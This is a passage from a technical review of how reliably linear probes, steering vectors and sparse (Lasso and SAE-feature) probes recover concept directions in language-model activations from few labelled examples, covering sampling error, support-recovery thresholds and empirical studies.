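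The table gives the average change from adding the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of negatives. The last row shows results for the email probes on spam in text messages.

| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
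| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty (MASK) | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The AUC gains come mostly where positives are scarcest, as the sampling formula would suggest, but the recall gain on MASK doesn't follow this pattern. The text-message results are more worrying for monitoring deployed models. Better estimates of the difference between two sets of emails did not reliably transfer to text messages, and recall fell in both ranges. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive.

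They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write extra positives based on one to ten real ones. It is unclear how many extra positives work best. According to the text, doubling the positives worked best for the top five probes, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. According to a figure caption, tripling worked best on average across 13 probe designs. The results may differ because they cover different sets of probes.

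Multiplying the number of positives by 10 or 20 made results worse on average, and manual checking showed that some of the synthetic emails were very similar. Results worsened most for probes based on class averages, while probes on SAE features kept improving. In the formula, near-copies add little to the effective number of positives, and any style they share shifts the positive average.

Larger Qwen-3 models also usually needed fewer positive examples to reach a given AUC, although a model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes beat one with 4 billion on text messages.

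These results probably overstate what a monitor could achieve. The five probes were the best performers in the same experiments, and the spam test included only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. Spam is also a familiar concept with many surface cues. The study did not test the plain mean difference or the discriminant. It measured how well the probes classified, not how stable the directions were, so its title is best read as a claim about AUC.

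### Accurate probes with unstable directions

Research on image models has measured stability directly. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction of a linear classifier trained to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random images. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compared ways of computing CAVs. Their own method takes the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples, which is parallel to the mean difference. They used 60 concept images and 60 random ones, in activation spaces with roughly a hundred thousand to more than a million dimensions. They redrew the random images 30 times and measured the average cosine between the resulting directions.

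Each cell in the table gives accuracy first and then this cosine, for three of their eight models.

| Estimator | ResNet50 | RegNetY | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (FastCAV) | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.59 |
| SVM | 0.87 / 0.40 | 0.98 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.39 |
| Discriminant | 0.72 / 0.08 | 0.63 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.56 |

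On RegNetY, the SVM was the most accurate of these four estimators, but its directions from different random images were nearly unrelated. Some of that instability comes from randomness in the training algorithm. The discriminant did poorly on two of the three models, as expected from Bickel and Levina's analysis, but it was the most accurate on ViT-B/16.

The mean difference was the most stable estimator on every model, but the design inflated its measured stability. The concept images stayed the same in all 30 repetitions, so every estimate contained the same error from those images. With 60 images on each side and similar noise in both, the estimated directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other even if the concept had no effect on the activations. An observed cosine of 0.80 between estimates implies that each has a cosine of about 0.77 with the true direction, and that two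 estimates sharing no images would have a cosine of only about 0.60 with each other.

The mean difference can also be a poor classifier. In one layer of ViT-B/16, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept for which the SVM reached 95% accuracy and the mean difference 55%. They think this happens when the class averages are close together compared with the spread of the activations. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the directions, and in most of those cases the mean difference was more accurate.

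In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. This holds for both logistic regression and the mean difference, and they confirm the trend on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. For the mean difference, the variance is tr(Σ)/N, which is the part of the sampling error above that comes from the negatives. For a stable direction, they recommend the mean difference with as many random examples as is practical.

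This analysis also treats the positive examples as fixed, so repeated runs can produce nearly the same wrong direction. In the earlier numerical example, two runs that share ten positives but each draw 1,000 new negatives would produce directions with a cosine of 0.99 with each other but only 0.58 with the true direction. A researcher has to vary the positives between runs to see the error caused by having so few of them.

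A more stable direction also doesn't guarantee a stable conclusion. Researchers often use CAVs to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the direction would raise the model's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs on which the step has almost no effect, where a tiny change in the direction flips the sign of the effect. They recommend averaging TCAV scores over many runs with a modest N.

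### How quickly steering vectors settle

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements of convergence for language models. Braun used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger delayed one. He ran each question through Llama-2-7B-Chat twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour appended and once with the answer that did not, and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13, where d = 4,096. The steering vector is the difference between the two activations, averaged over questions.

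Braun compared vectors from small subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But the reference included the subsets, which raises the cosine. A subset of 100 pairs would have a cosine of √(100/500) = 0.45 with the reference even if the pairs had no direction in common. Correcting for the overlap with the sampling formula lowers 0.90 to about 0.87 and 0.95 to about 0.93. Even after this correction, 100 to 150 pairs give a fairly stable vector, at least for these datasets and this way of writing the pairs.

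Convergence speed depended heavily on how the pairs were written. When Braun replaced the appended answers with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. This is probably because the instructions make every pair differ in a similar way, whereas appended answers add the difference between "A" and "B", which changes sign from question to question.

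A vector that converges quickly may therefore have converged on the effect of a particular wording. Braun tried seven prompt formats, and the cosines between the resulting vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the lowest values come from comparing activations at different tokens, but even among the formats that appended an answer, the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.86. The sampling formula gives the distance to the average that unlimited examples from one source would produce, but doesn't include the distance between that average and the concept.

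The study's main question was why steering vectors are unreliable. On average, adding the vector moved the model towards the intended answer, but for about a third of test questions it moved the model the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No prompt format was clearly better than the others, which suggests that poor wording isn't the only cause.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well: the cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean, and the separation of the classes along that mean difference. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction describes the behaviour well.

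In datasets where steering worked well, the estimated direction also converged faster. This adds little evidence beyond the first predictor, the agreement between pair differences, because that agreement is the same signal-to-noise ratio that sets the speed of convergence in the formula. The link between that ratio and successful steering is an empirical finding, but it is a correlation over 36 datasets in one model.

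Braun also found that, even on datasets where the classes overlapped along the mean difference, the discriminant separated them fully and logistic regression almost fully. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because each probe was scored on the same 1,000 activations it was fitted to. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

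Different directions can also have similar effects on behaviour. Braun's seven formats produced vectors that pointed in different directions but mostly succeeded on the same datasets. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3 12B, a vector trained on one benchmark also worked on a second, although it was not aligned with the second benchmark's own vector. The two vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosine harder to interpret. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sources had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour, so agreement between estimates doesn't prove that the model uses the direction.

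### Measuring stability with the labels at hand

A researcher can estimate the sampling error without a large reference set by splitting the labelled examples into two halves, each with half the positives and half the negatives, and computing a mean difference from each. If the cosine between the two mean differences is r, the direction computed from all the examples has an expected cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the direction that unlimited data from the same source would give. An r of 0.20 gives an expected cosine of 0.58, and an expected cosine of 0.90 requires an r of about 0.68. Averaging r over many random splits makes the estimate less noisy.

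As with a test split, the two halves should not share sources. If both use the same wordings, r will be high even when the direction depends mostly on those wordings. In Noël's study, directions from different combinations of wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. If the combinations were independent draws, the direction from one combination would have a cosine of about 0.61 with the direction they share, and the average of six such directions would have a cosine of about 0.88 with it.

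## When sparse regression can find the few features that matter

In the earlier numerical example, the direction estimated from ten positives and ten negatives had a cosine of only 0.45 with the true direction. Researchers usually justify ruling out most of the 2,000 dimensions in advance by saying that the concept is sparse, meaning that only a few of the many things that could matter do. But they use "sparse" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

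### Four claims called sparsity

| Claim | Example | After a rotation of the activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Few active features: any one input contains only k of the features a model can represent | A sentence activates 50 of a dictionary's 16,384 features | Still true |
| Few neurons: only a few coordinates of the activation carry the concept | Five of 4,096 numbers contain all the information about the label | Usually false |
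| Few predictive features: the label depends on only s features in a dictionary | Five of 16,384 features predict the label | Still true, if the dictionary rotates too |
| Low rank: the activations vary along only a few directions in total | Nearly all the variation lies in a 50-dimensional subspace | Still true |

Predicting a label can require many dictionary features even when only a few are active on each input. If a dictionary has a separate feature for each sport, a sports article might activate only one or two of them, but a probe for "is about sport" needs them all.

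The claim about neurons depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a concept's direction is the first neuron axis, (1, 0, 0, …), in a 4,096-dimensional space. A random rotation turns it into a vector with 4,096 non-zero entries, typically about 1/64 in size, so no small set of neurons represents the concept. Shi and colleagues give a two-dimensional version with two features that each lie along a neuron axis. After a 45° rotation, each neuron responds to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles.

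A rotation preserves low rank because it keeps lengths and angles the same, so a 50-dimensional subspace becomes another 50-dimensional subspace. The mean difference and the discriminant rotate with the data, so their predictions stay the same. The Lasso solution does not rotate with the data, because the Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which a rotation can change. In the example, the rotation raises this sum for the concept's direction from 1 to about 51, so the Lasso now penalises that direction much more heavily.

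Running the Lasso on raw activations therefore assumes that the neuron axes are special. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a rotation can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for the residual stream. The assumption is more plausible for the neurons inside a layer, because the layer applies a non-linear function to each one separately.

Low-rank structure can help even without the Lasso. If the researcher in the opening example knew a 50-dimensional subspace that contained the true direction, projecting the activations onto it would cut the total noise variance from 20 to 0.5 and raise the expected cosine, by the sampling formula, from 0.45 to 0.95. The researcher could use unlabelled text to find the subspace in which activations vary most, but the direction for a concept that causes little variation may lie mostly outside it.

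### How many examples the Lasso needs

The Lasso estimates coefficients β for p candidate variables from n examples by minimising

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome for example i and xᵢ contains its values for the p candidates. The penalty λ sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The aim is to recover the support, the set of s variables whose true coefficients are not zero.

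Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many examples this takes when the variables are independent and Gaussian, and the outcome is a weighted sum of s of them plus Gaussian noise. The threshold is

n ≈ 2s·log(p − s) + s + 1

with natural logarithms. As the problem grows, the chance that the Lasso finds exactly the right variables with the right signs approaches 1 if n is above the threshold by any fixed proportion and λ is well chosen. If n is below it by any fixed proportion, the chance approaches 0 whatever the penalty.

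| Relevant variables, s | p = 4,096 | p = 16,384 | p = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 42 | 58 |
| 5 | 89 | 103 | 145 |
| 10 | 177 | 205 | 288 |
| 20 | 354 | 409 | 576 |

The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4,096 candidates to about a million multiplies it by only 1.6, whereas going from five relevant variables to ten doubles it. According to the formula, forty examples are enough to find two relevant variables among 4,096 candidates, or one among 16,384.

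The formula follows from how irrelevant variables get in. The penalty pulls each relevant coefficient towards zero by about λ, so the residual (the part of the outcome that the fit leaves unexplained) still contains a little of every relevant variable. An irrelevant variable enters the fit if its average product with the residual is larger than λ. Ignoring the noise in the outcome, these average products are Gaussian with a standard deviation of about λ√(s/(n − s − 1)), and the largest of p − s of them is about √(2·log(p − s)) standard deviations from zero. All of them stay below λ if

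2s·log(p − s) / (n − s − 1) < 1

which rearranges to the threshold.

The result holds in the limit as n, p and s all become large. Wainwright's simulations used 128 to 512 candidates, more than ten of them relevant, and the success rate rose steeply near the predicted sample size. A search for five features among 4,096 has a far smaller share of relevant variables, so 89 is better treated as a rough estimate than a guarantee.

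### What the threshold assumes

The threshold needs four conditions, all of which are doubtful for activations:

- The outcome depends on exactly s of the candidate variables. A concept that involves 100 of 4,096 neurons would need about 1,760 examples.
- Every relevant coefficient is large enough to stand out from the penalty and the noise.
- The noise in the outcome is limited and unrelated to the variables.
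- The variables satisfy incoherence, which means that the relevant variables do not predict any irrelevant one too well. Independent variables satisfy it automatically.

*Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization* (Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues, 2011) gives explicit constants for how large the coefficients must be when the variables are independent and Gaussian. The table applies the paper's conditions to five relevant variables among 4,096 candidates.

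| Examples | Smallest coefficient, in standard deviations of the noise | Variance that five equal coefficients would explain |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 6.9 | 99.6% |
| 190 | 2.3 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 74% |

With around a hundred examples, the guarantee covers only outcomes with almost no noise. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the Lasso will often succeed with smaller coefficients. Dossal and colleagues also show that, if some coefficients are too small, the Lasso can still recover part of the support with the correct signs. That may be enough for a researcher looking for one good direction.

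SAE features also violate the assumption that variables are Gaussian, because they are zero on most inputs. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (Omidiran and Wainwright, 2018) studies variables that are zero in a random share of examples and Gaussian in the rest. The threshold stays the same for any fixed share. But the paper also proves that no method can reliably recover the support unless each relevant variable is non-zero in enough examples.

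The same problem arises with rare SAE features, although the paper is not about language models. A feature that is active on 1% of texts has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of forty. This matters less for a feature that is active whenever the concept is present, since a balanced sample would contain about twenty cases, than for features that mark one rare form of the concept.

### What binary labels change

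Wainwright's outcome is a real number, but concept labels usually take only two values. Sparse logistic regression handles this by combining the Lasso's penalty with the logistic loss described earlier. One-bit compressed sensing studies a closely related problem in which each label is only the sign of a weighted sum:

yᵢ = sign(xᵢ·β + noise)

Without noise, doubling β leaves every label unchanged, so a researcher can learn the direction of β from the labels but not its length. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants only the direction. If the variables are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the average of yᵢxᵢ points along β, so methods designed for real-valued outcomes, including the ordinary Lasso, can still find the right direction.

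Keeping only the sign of the outcome makes relevant variables harder to find. Without noise, each of five equally important variables has a correlation of 0.45 with a real-valued outcome but only 0.36 with its sign. In a sample of 89 examples, the largest chance correlation among 4,091 irrelevant variables is typically about 0.39, between those two values. To get the same margin over chance with signs as with real values, the researcher needs about π/2 times as many examples, or roughly 140. This rule of thumb assumes Gaussian variables and clean labels, and mislabelled examples raise the number further.

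Weak variables are especially hard to detect. Suppose one variable has a coefficient of 1 and another has a coefficient of 0.1. Dropping the weaker one changes the sign of the sum in only 3.2% of examples. In a sample of forty, there is a 28% chance that dropping it changes no labels, in which case the data contain no evidence for the weaker variable.

Many wrong sets of variables can also fit a small sample of binary labels. With forty randomly labelled examples and 4,096 independent variables, the expected number of sets that separate the two classes perfectly with a boundary through zero is 0.0006 for pairs, 16 for sets of three and 1.6 billion for sets of five. Perfect separation of forty labels is therefore evidence that a pair of variables is related to the labels, but not that a set of five is.

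For sets of five, the expected number falls below one at 75 examples. Ruling out a set with four of the five relevant variables takes more examples, because such a set fits much better than chance.

For one-bit compressed sensing, the number of examples needed for a guarantee typically grows as s·log(p/s), much like Wainwright's threshold. But these guarantees usually bound the angle between the estimated and true directions and do not ensure recovery of the exact support. The figures of 89 and 103 do not apply to binary labels.

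### A case where more examples do not help

Features measured inside a model are rarely independent. Suppose three features, A, B and C, each have variance 1. A and B are uncorrelated and have equal positive effects on the outcome. C has no effect of its own, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them.

We can check incoherence by predicting the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's effect, and adding the results. For C, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Dossal and colleagues note that, even without noise, the Lasso can recover exactly the relevant features, with the correct signs, only if the absolute value of this sum is at most 1 for every irrelevant feature.

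The reason is that C is a cheap substitute. A coefficient of 1 on C does much of the work of coefficients of 0.6 on both A and B. It adds 1 to the penalty while saving 1.2, and the Lasso gives C some weight for that reason. If the true coefficients of A and B are both 1, the results with unlimited data are:

| Penalty λ | Features selected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | None |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | C only |
| Above 0 but below 0.7 | A, B and C |

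The Lasso doesn't select exactly A and B, the correct features, at any penalty strength. With a fairly strong penalty, it selects only C, the irrelevant feature. With a weak penalty, C's coefficient is small (0.07 at λ = 0.1) but not zero. Removing the penalty gives ordinary regression, which doesn't set any coefficient to exactly zero when the data are noisy.

The condition depends on the signs of the effects as well as the correlations. If B had a negative effect, the sum for C would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and C would not violate the condition. If there are five uncorrelated relevant features, all with positive effects, a correlation of just over 0.2 with each is enough for an irrelevant feature to violate it.

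Correlations make the number of examples needed hard to predict even when the condition holds. Suppose five of 4,096 variables are relevant, one irrelevant variable has a correlation of 0.4 with each of two relevant ones, and all other variables are independent. The sum is then 0.8, which is within the limit. For correlated variables, Wainwright gives separate upper and lower bounds instead of a single threshold. In this example, they guarantee success only above about 3,260 examples and failure only below about 7. The upper bound is very cautious because it allows for every irrelevant variable being as strongly correlated with the relevant ones as the worst one is.

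Many features tend to occur together in language. Vompa (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December" in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. A model may represent the two with similar directions, and a dictionary may have a feature for each. If the concept depends on one of them, the Lasso may be almost as likely to select the other when the sample is small.

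Transforming the variables to remove their correlations does not solve this, because each new variable is a mixture of old ones and the label no longer depends on only a few. For any support that seems plausible, a researcher can use unlabelled text to estimate whether the Lasso could have found it, since incoherence depends only on the correlations between features and the signs of the proposed effects.

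### Trying every combination

A researcher could avoid the penalty by fitting every possible set of s variables and keeping the one that fits best. In the example above, the pair A and B explains the outcome better than any other pair, so with enough data this search would find them, even though the Lasso fails.

There are too many sets of variables to test every one. There are about 9.6 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five variables from 4,096, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 years. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that always does it.

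With few labels, this obstacle matters less, because the lack of information is a tighter limit than computing time. Forty binary labels can rarely identify more than two variables, and there are only 8.4 million pairs to test. Testing all sets of three would take about three hours at the same speed, but many of them would fit by chance, as the count above showed.

For independent variables, an exhaustive search may also gain little over the Lasso. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, studied how many examples any method would need, however much computation it used. When relevant variables are a small share of the candidates and their squared coefficients are around 1/s, this number grows at the same rate as the Lasso's threshold, so a better algorithm could save only a constant factor. The difference is large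 when the relevant variables are a fixed proportion of the candidates, but a researcher with tens of labels is never in that situation, because even the best possible method then needs a number of examples proportional to p, and the Lasso needs more.

The comparison does not cover correlated variables, for which an exhaustive search over pairs is a useful check on the Lasso's selection. If several pairs fit almost equally well, the labels probably don't contain enough information to choose between them.

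### Using a dictionary of features

The Lasso needs variables in which the concept is sparse, and individual neurons may not provide them. A researcher can instead use the features of an SAE, recording how strongly each one activates on the labelled examples and running the sparse regression on those values. With five relevant features out of 16,384, the threshold is 103 examples, only 14 more than with five relevant neurons out of 4,096.

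With this approach, the difficulty is finding a dictionary that represents the concept with few features. If the dictionary has one feature for the concept, 21 examples might be enough by the same formula. If it splits the concept over twenty features, the number rises to 409. If it has no suitable features, the label may depend weakly on hundreds of others, and sparse regression loses its advantage.

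A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the model's own features. Shi and colleagues review theoretical work in which the best solution to the SAE training objective recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

Even with a perfect dictionary, we still have to recover each feature's strength from an activation in which many features overlap. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. Linear representation, described earlier, means that the activation is a sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a fixed linear probe can recover each feature's strength to within a chosen error.

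The direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction used to read it. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) gives 1 for "cat" but also 0.6 for "happy", while the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Haufe and colleagues described this as the difference between patterns and weights in brain recordings. An SAE also has one set of weights for reading a feature and another for writing it back into the activation. Garg and colleagues show that the two directions for a feature can be almost at right angles, unless both vectors must have a length close to 1.

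Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs so that linear probes can read all of m features, whichever k of them are active. A non-linear method needs on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and order k²·log m is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d, but the number active at once cannot grow much faster than the square root of d. Adding a constant and a simple non-linear function to each probe, as an SAE's encoder does, does not significantly change this limit.

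The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from every active feature has the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each of the k features must contribute less than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

Vompa replaces the worst case with a typical one. If the feature directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, positive and negative interference partly cancel. The total grows roughly as √k, and order k·log m dimensions are enough. Without noise, Vompa's condition is

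d ≥ (2k/ε²)·log(2m/δ)

where δ is the chance that the error exceeds ε for at least one feature.

For m = 16,384, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 34 active features. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound guarantees only 4 in the same space, because its guarantee covers every combination of active features. To cover every combination of 34, it would need about 222,000 dimensions.

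The two results address different questions, so they do not conflict. Vompa's bound is closer to what happens on an ordinary sentence, but it assumes random directions and little noise in the activation. In a trained model, related features may lie close together, which makes their interference less likely to cancel. Vompa tested the theory on synthetic dictionaries, mostly with random directions, so these tests can't show how well it describes the features of a trained language model.

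Both bounds count dimensions, not labels. They concern a different problem from the Lasso's, although the mathematics is similar:

| | Reading features from one activation | Finding features that predict a label |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The d numbers in the activation | The n labelled examples |
| Candidates | m features | p features |
| Non-zero values | k features active on the input | s features with an effect on the label |
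| Size needed | Vompa: order k·log m; Garg and colleagues: nearly k²·log m | Wainwright: about 2s·log(p − s) + s + 1 |

A wider layer can make the feature strengths more accurate, but it gives no information about which features the label depends on. Extra labels don't correct the SAE's errors in measuring those strengths. These errors act as noise in the regression and weaken the measured link between each feature and the label, so the researcher needs more examples than the threshold.

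Vompa also argues that language models may pack features more densely than standard SAEs can read, since transformers can decode non-linearly over several steps. A concept could then be available to the model but missing or badly distorted in the variables the researcher gives to the Lasso.

### Predictors of the label are not causes of the output

Even when the dictionary is accurate, the examples are plentiful and the Lasso recovers the support exactly, the support is only the set of features that help to predict the label.

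In the toy model, the correct support for predicting the label contains both axes, because the formatting cue adds information that the noisy value along u lacks. If both axes have variance 1, the correlation with the label is 0.71 for u and 0.78 for v. With unlimited data, the Lasso selects nothing when λ is above 0.78, only v when λ is between 0.61 and 0.78, and both axes when λ is below 0.61. A researcher who increased λ until one feature remained would keep v, which has no effect on the model's output.

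Replacing the labels with the model's own output margin gives a better result here. The margin equals the value along u, so v adds nothing once u is in the regression, and the correct support is u alone. But if the dictionary lacks u, the regression selects v instead, because v has a correlation of 0.55 with the margin.

A feature can also be readable even if the model never learned to use it. Shi and colleagues describe a result that if an untrained layer with random weights is wide enough, a linear readout can recover whether any given pair of its inputs is active together. A sparse probe could therefore select "A and B are both present" as a feature of a trained model even if later layers never use it.

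To find out which features affect the output, the researcher has to change them independently and measure the result, for instance by running the regression on randomised perturbations of the activation.

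## How sparse probes perform on real models with few labels

The Lasso saves labels only if the label depends on a few of the candidate variables. Theory can't establish whether real concepts meet that condition in a real model, so researchers have tested it with sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to k variables. The variables were neurons at first and are now usually SAE features. So far, sparse probes have helped researchers see what a probe relies on, but they have not reliably beaten ordinary probes when labels are scarce.

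### Sparse probes on neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse probes on the neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, its parts of speech and the occupations of the people it mentions.

A single neuron was enough to detect some properties. One in the middle layers could detect French text, and another could detect code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly changed its error on other text. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2%.

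Other properties were spread over several neurons. In early layers, individual neurons seemed to detect phrases such as "social security" almost perfectly on the probing dataset, but on more varied text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the values of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

A small labelled set makes this mistake more likely, because its negative examples rarely include the unrelated inputs that a neuron also responds to. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are positive, with recall, and its maximum is 1.) Titles accounted for less than half of that neuron's activations, and most of the rest were section headings. The score was high because the dataset underrepresented text other than titles.

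Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the sparsest probe can leave out a neuron that matters if another neuron carries the same information in the dataset. The neurons a sparse probe selects are therefore enough to predict the label, but the model may rely on neurons that the probe left out.

### The procedure with SAE features

Kantamneni and colleagues replaced neurons with SAE features. The first five steps below are theirs, and the sixth matters most when labels are few.

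1. Run the model on each labelled text and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder, which gives a strength for every feature in the dictionary.
3. For each feature, subtract its average strength on the negative examples from its average strength on the positive ones.
4. Keep the k features with the largest absolute differences.
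5. Fit a logistic regression to these k strengths with the Lasso's penalty.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on different subsets of the labels and see which features keep coming back.

The ranking in step 3 depends on each feature's scale. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that it can favour a feature with large values over one that separates the classes better, and they report that normalising helps when k is below 32. Suppose a dictionary for the toy model has one feature for each axis. The class difference is 2 along u and 1.6 along v, so a probe with k = 1 keeps u. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation within a class gives 2.00 for u and 2.53 for v, so the probe keeps v instead. Neither ranking depends on which axis the model uses.

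#### Choosing k

Sparse probes usually do better with more features when data is plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues found that test AUC rose with k, the number of features, on almost all their datasets, which suggests that most of the labels depended on many dictionary features. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to read and k = 128 for accuracy, and they acknowledge that they chose these settings partly from test scores.

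With tens of labels, many useful features will not make the list. The table gives the AUC a feature needs for a roughly even chance of ranking in the top k out of 16,384. These values hold if the other features are irrelevant, all features are independent and Gaussian, and the researcher has normalised the differences.

| Examples per class | AUC needed for the top 16 | AUC needed for the top 128 |
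|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Raising k from 16 to 128 adds some features that are only slightly weaker, but most of the rest will be irrelevant. Cross-validation can't settle the choice between the two values. With twenty examples per class, the measured AUC of a probe whose true AUC is 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the likely difference between the two settings. With so few labels, it seems better to fix a small k in advance than to search for the best one.

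#### Selecting and fitting on the same labels

Using the same few labels to select features and to fit the probe can make a worthless probe look excellent. Suppose a researcher labels forty examples at random, twenty of each kind, so no feature has any real connection to the labels. Among 16,384 independent Gaussian features, the best one typically has an AUC of about 0.86 on those forty examples. Adding up the top 16, with their signs matched to the labels, gives an AUC above 0.99.

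Cross-validation does not expose this if the researcher selects the features before splitting the data, because the held-out examples have already influenced the selection. The score stays close to 1, although the probe's true AUC on new text is 0.5. Selecting the features again within each fold, using only its training examples, solves the problem. The experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) do this.

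For step 6, the strictest test is to split the labels into two halves and select features from each half separately. Features with large or variable strengths can reach both lists by chance, especially without normalisation. This can raise the overlap above the average of 0.016 features that two lists of 16 would share if all 16,384 features were equally likely to be selected, so one or two shared features may not be strong evidence. Repeating the split with shuffled labels shows how much overlap to expect by chance. A feature that passes is stably correlated with the label, but it could still track a cue such as the full stops in the ChatGPT dataset.

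### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The alternatives, all trained on raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

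They called their main test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on a separate test set. They did this once with only the other methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC is what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes. Choosing by validation AUC avoids the common error of trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

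| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | With and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
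| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, though the team did not repeat the covariate shift test on that model.

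The scarcity result is harder to interpret for the smallest training sets. With 2 or 3 examples, the researchers had to choose a method by its training score, and with 4 to 12 they validated on two examples at a time. Many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At these sizes, the test therefore mostly shows the effect of using an SAE probe by default. This doesn't change the conclusion much, because SAE probes also had a lower average AUC than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

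The team tried to improve SAE probes under covariate shift by removing features that looked irrelevant. They started with eight features for each of three tasks and had a language model rank them by their written descriptions. Keeping only the top feature raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. On the third task, the probe did better with all eight. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

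These results don't contradict the theory of the Lasso, because most of these labels did not seem to depend on only a few features.

The study measured only how well the probes classify. Probes with nearly the same AUC can point in very different directions, so its results on the 113 datasets can't show whether SAE probes or ordinary probes come closer to a causal direction.

### Why a method can win on some datasets but not on average

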